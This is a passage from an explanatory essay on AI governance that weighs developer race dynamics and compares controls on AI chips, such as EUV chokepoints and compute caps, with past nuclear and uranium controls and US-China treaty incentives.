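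A developer can reply that it is more careful than its rivals and so less likely to lose control. That may be true, and if so, it matters who builds first. But the developer has to show that it is safer by enough to outweigh the danger it adds by building at all. Spending on safety can also increase the overall risk. In a model that Hatz describes, it does so by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner.

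AI Impacts notes that the risk from nuclear power grows roughly with the number of power stations, so a country that builds half as many has about half the risk. A single AI system, by contrast, might endanger the whole world. If so, persuading most developers to stop would still leave a serious danger, although Gan's model suggests that each project removed would help.

### Are chips easier to control than uranium?

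Aguirre thinks governments can restrain AI more easily than the inevitability argument suggests. Only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so governments could enforce limits through them. He proposes legal caps on the computing power used to train a model and to run it, which security features built into the chips would help enforce. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, but his claim about the supply chain doesn't depend on his views about AI's danger.

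The comparison with uranium partly supports him. The American hold on uranium failed once Soviet prospectors found new deposits, but a rival has to learn to make an EUV machine, which is a narrower chokepoint than most past technologies had. China may need until the late 2030s to mass-produce advanced chips with its own EUV machines.

In other ways chips are harder to control. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who support controls on computing power, acknowledge that chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones would be harder for inspectors to detect than uranium. They also acknowledge that once a developer releases a trained model, others can use it without the chips that made it. Mauricio Baker, also in Hatz's review, is more hopeful. He thinks checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it is for some nuclear treaties, provided that inspectors concentrate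 on hardware and governments develop the methods in advance.

The chokepoint is also temporary. It works best while a dangerous model needs many new chips from a few suppliers. Cheaper training, Chinese chipmaking and the chips already sold weaken it, so Aguirre's argument is stronger for the next several years than for the 2040s.

Control over the chip supply would help governments enforce a common rule, but some of them would first have to want one. It would not make it worthwhile for one developer to hold back alone. So far the United States has used this control mainly to slow China while its own firms continue. Chinese leaders have little more reason to trust a rule that rests on the same controls than the Soviets had to trust the American plan of 1946. According to Hatz's summary, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both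 superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in limiting the spread of the bomb. On that view, control over chips would not give the United States and China a reason to sign an agreement.
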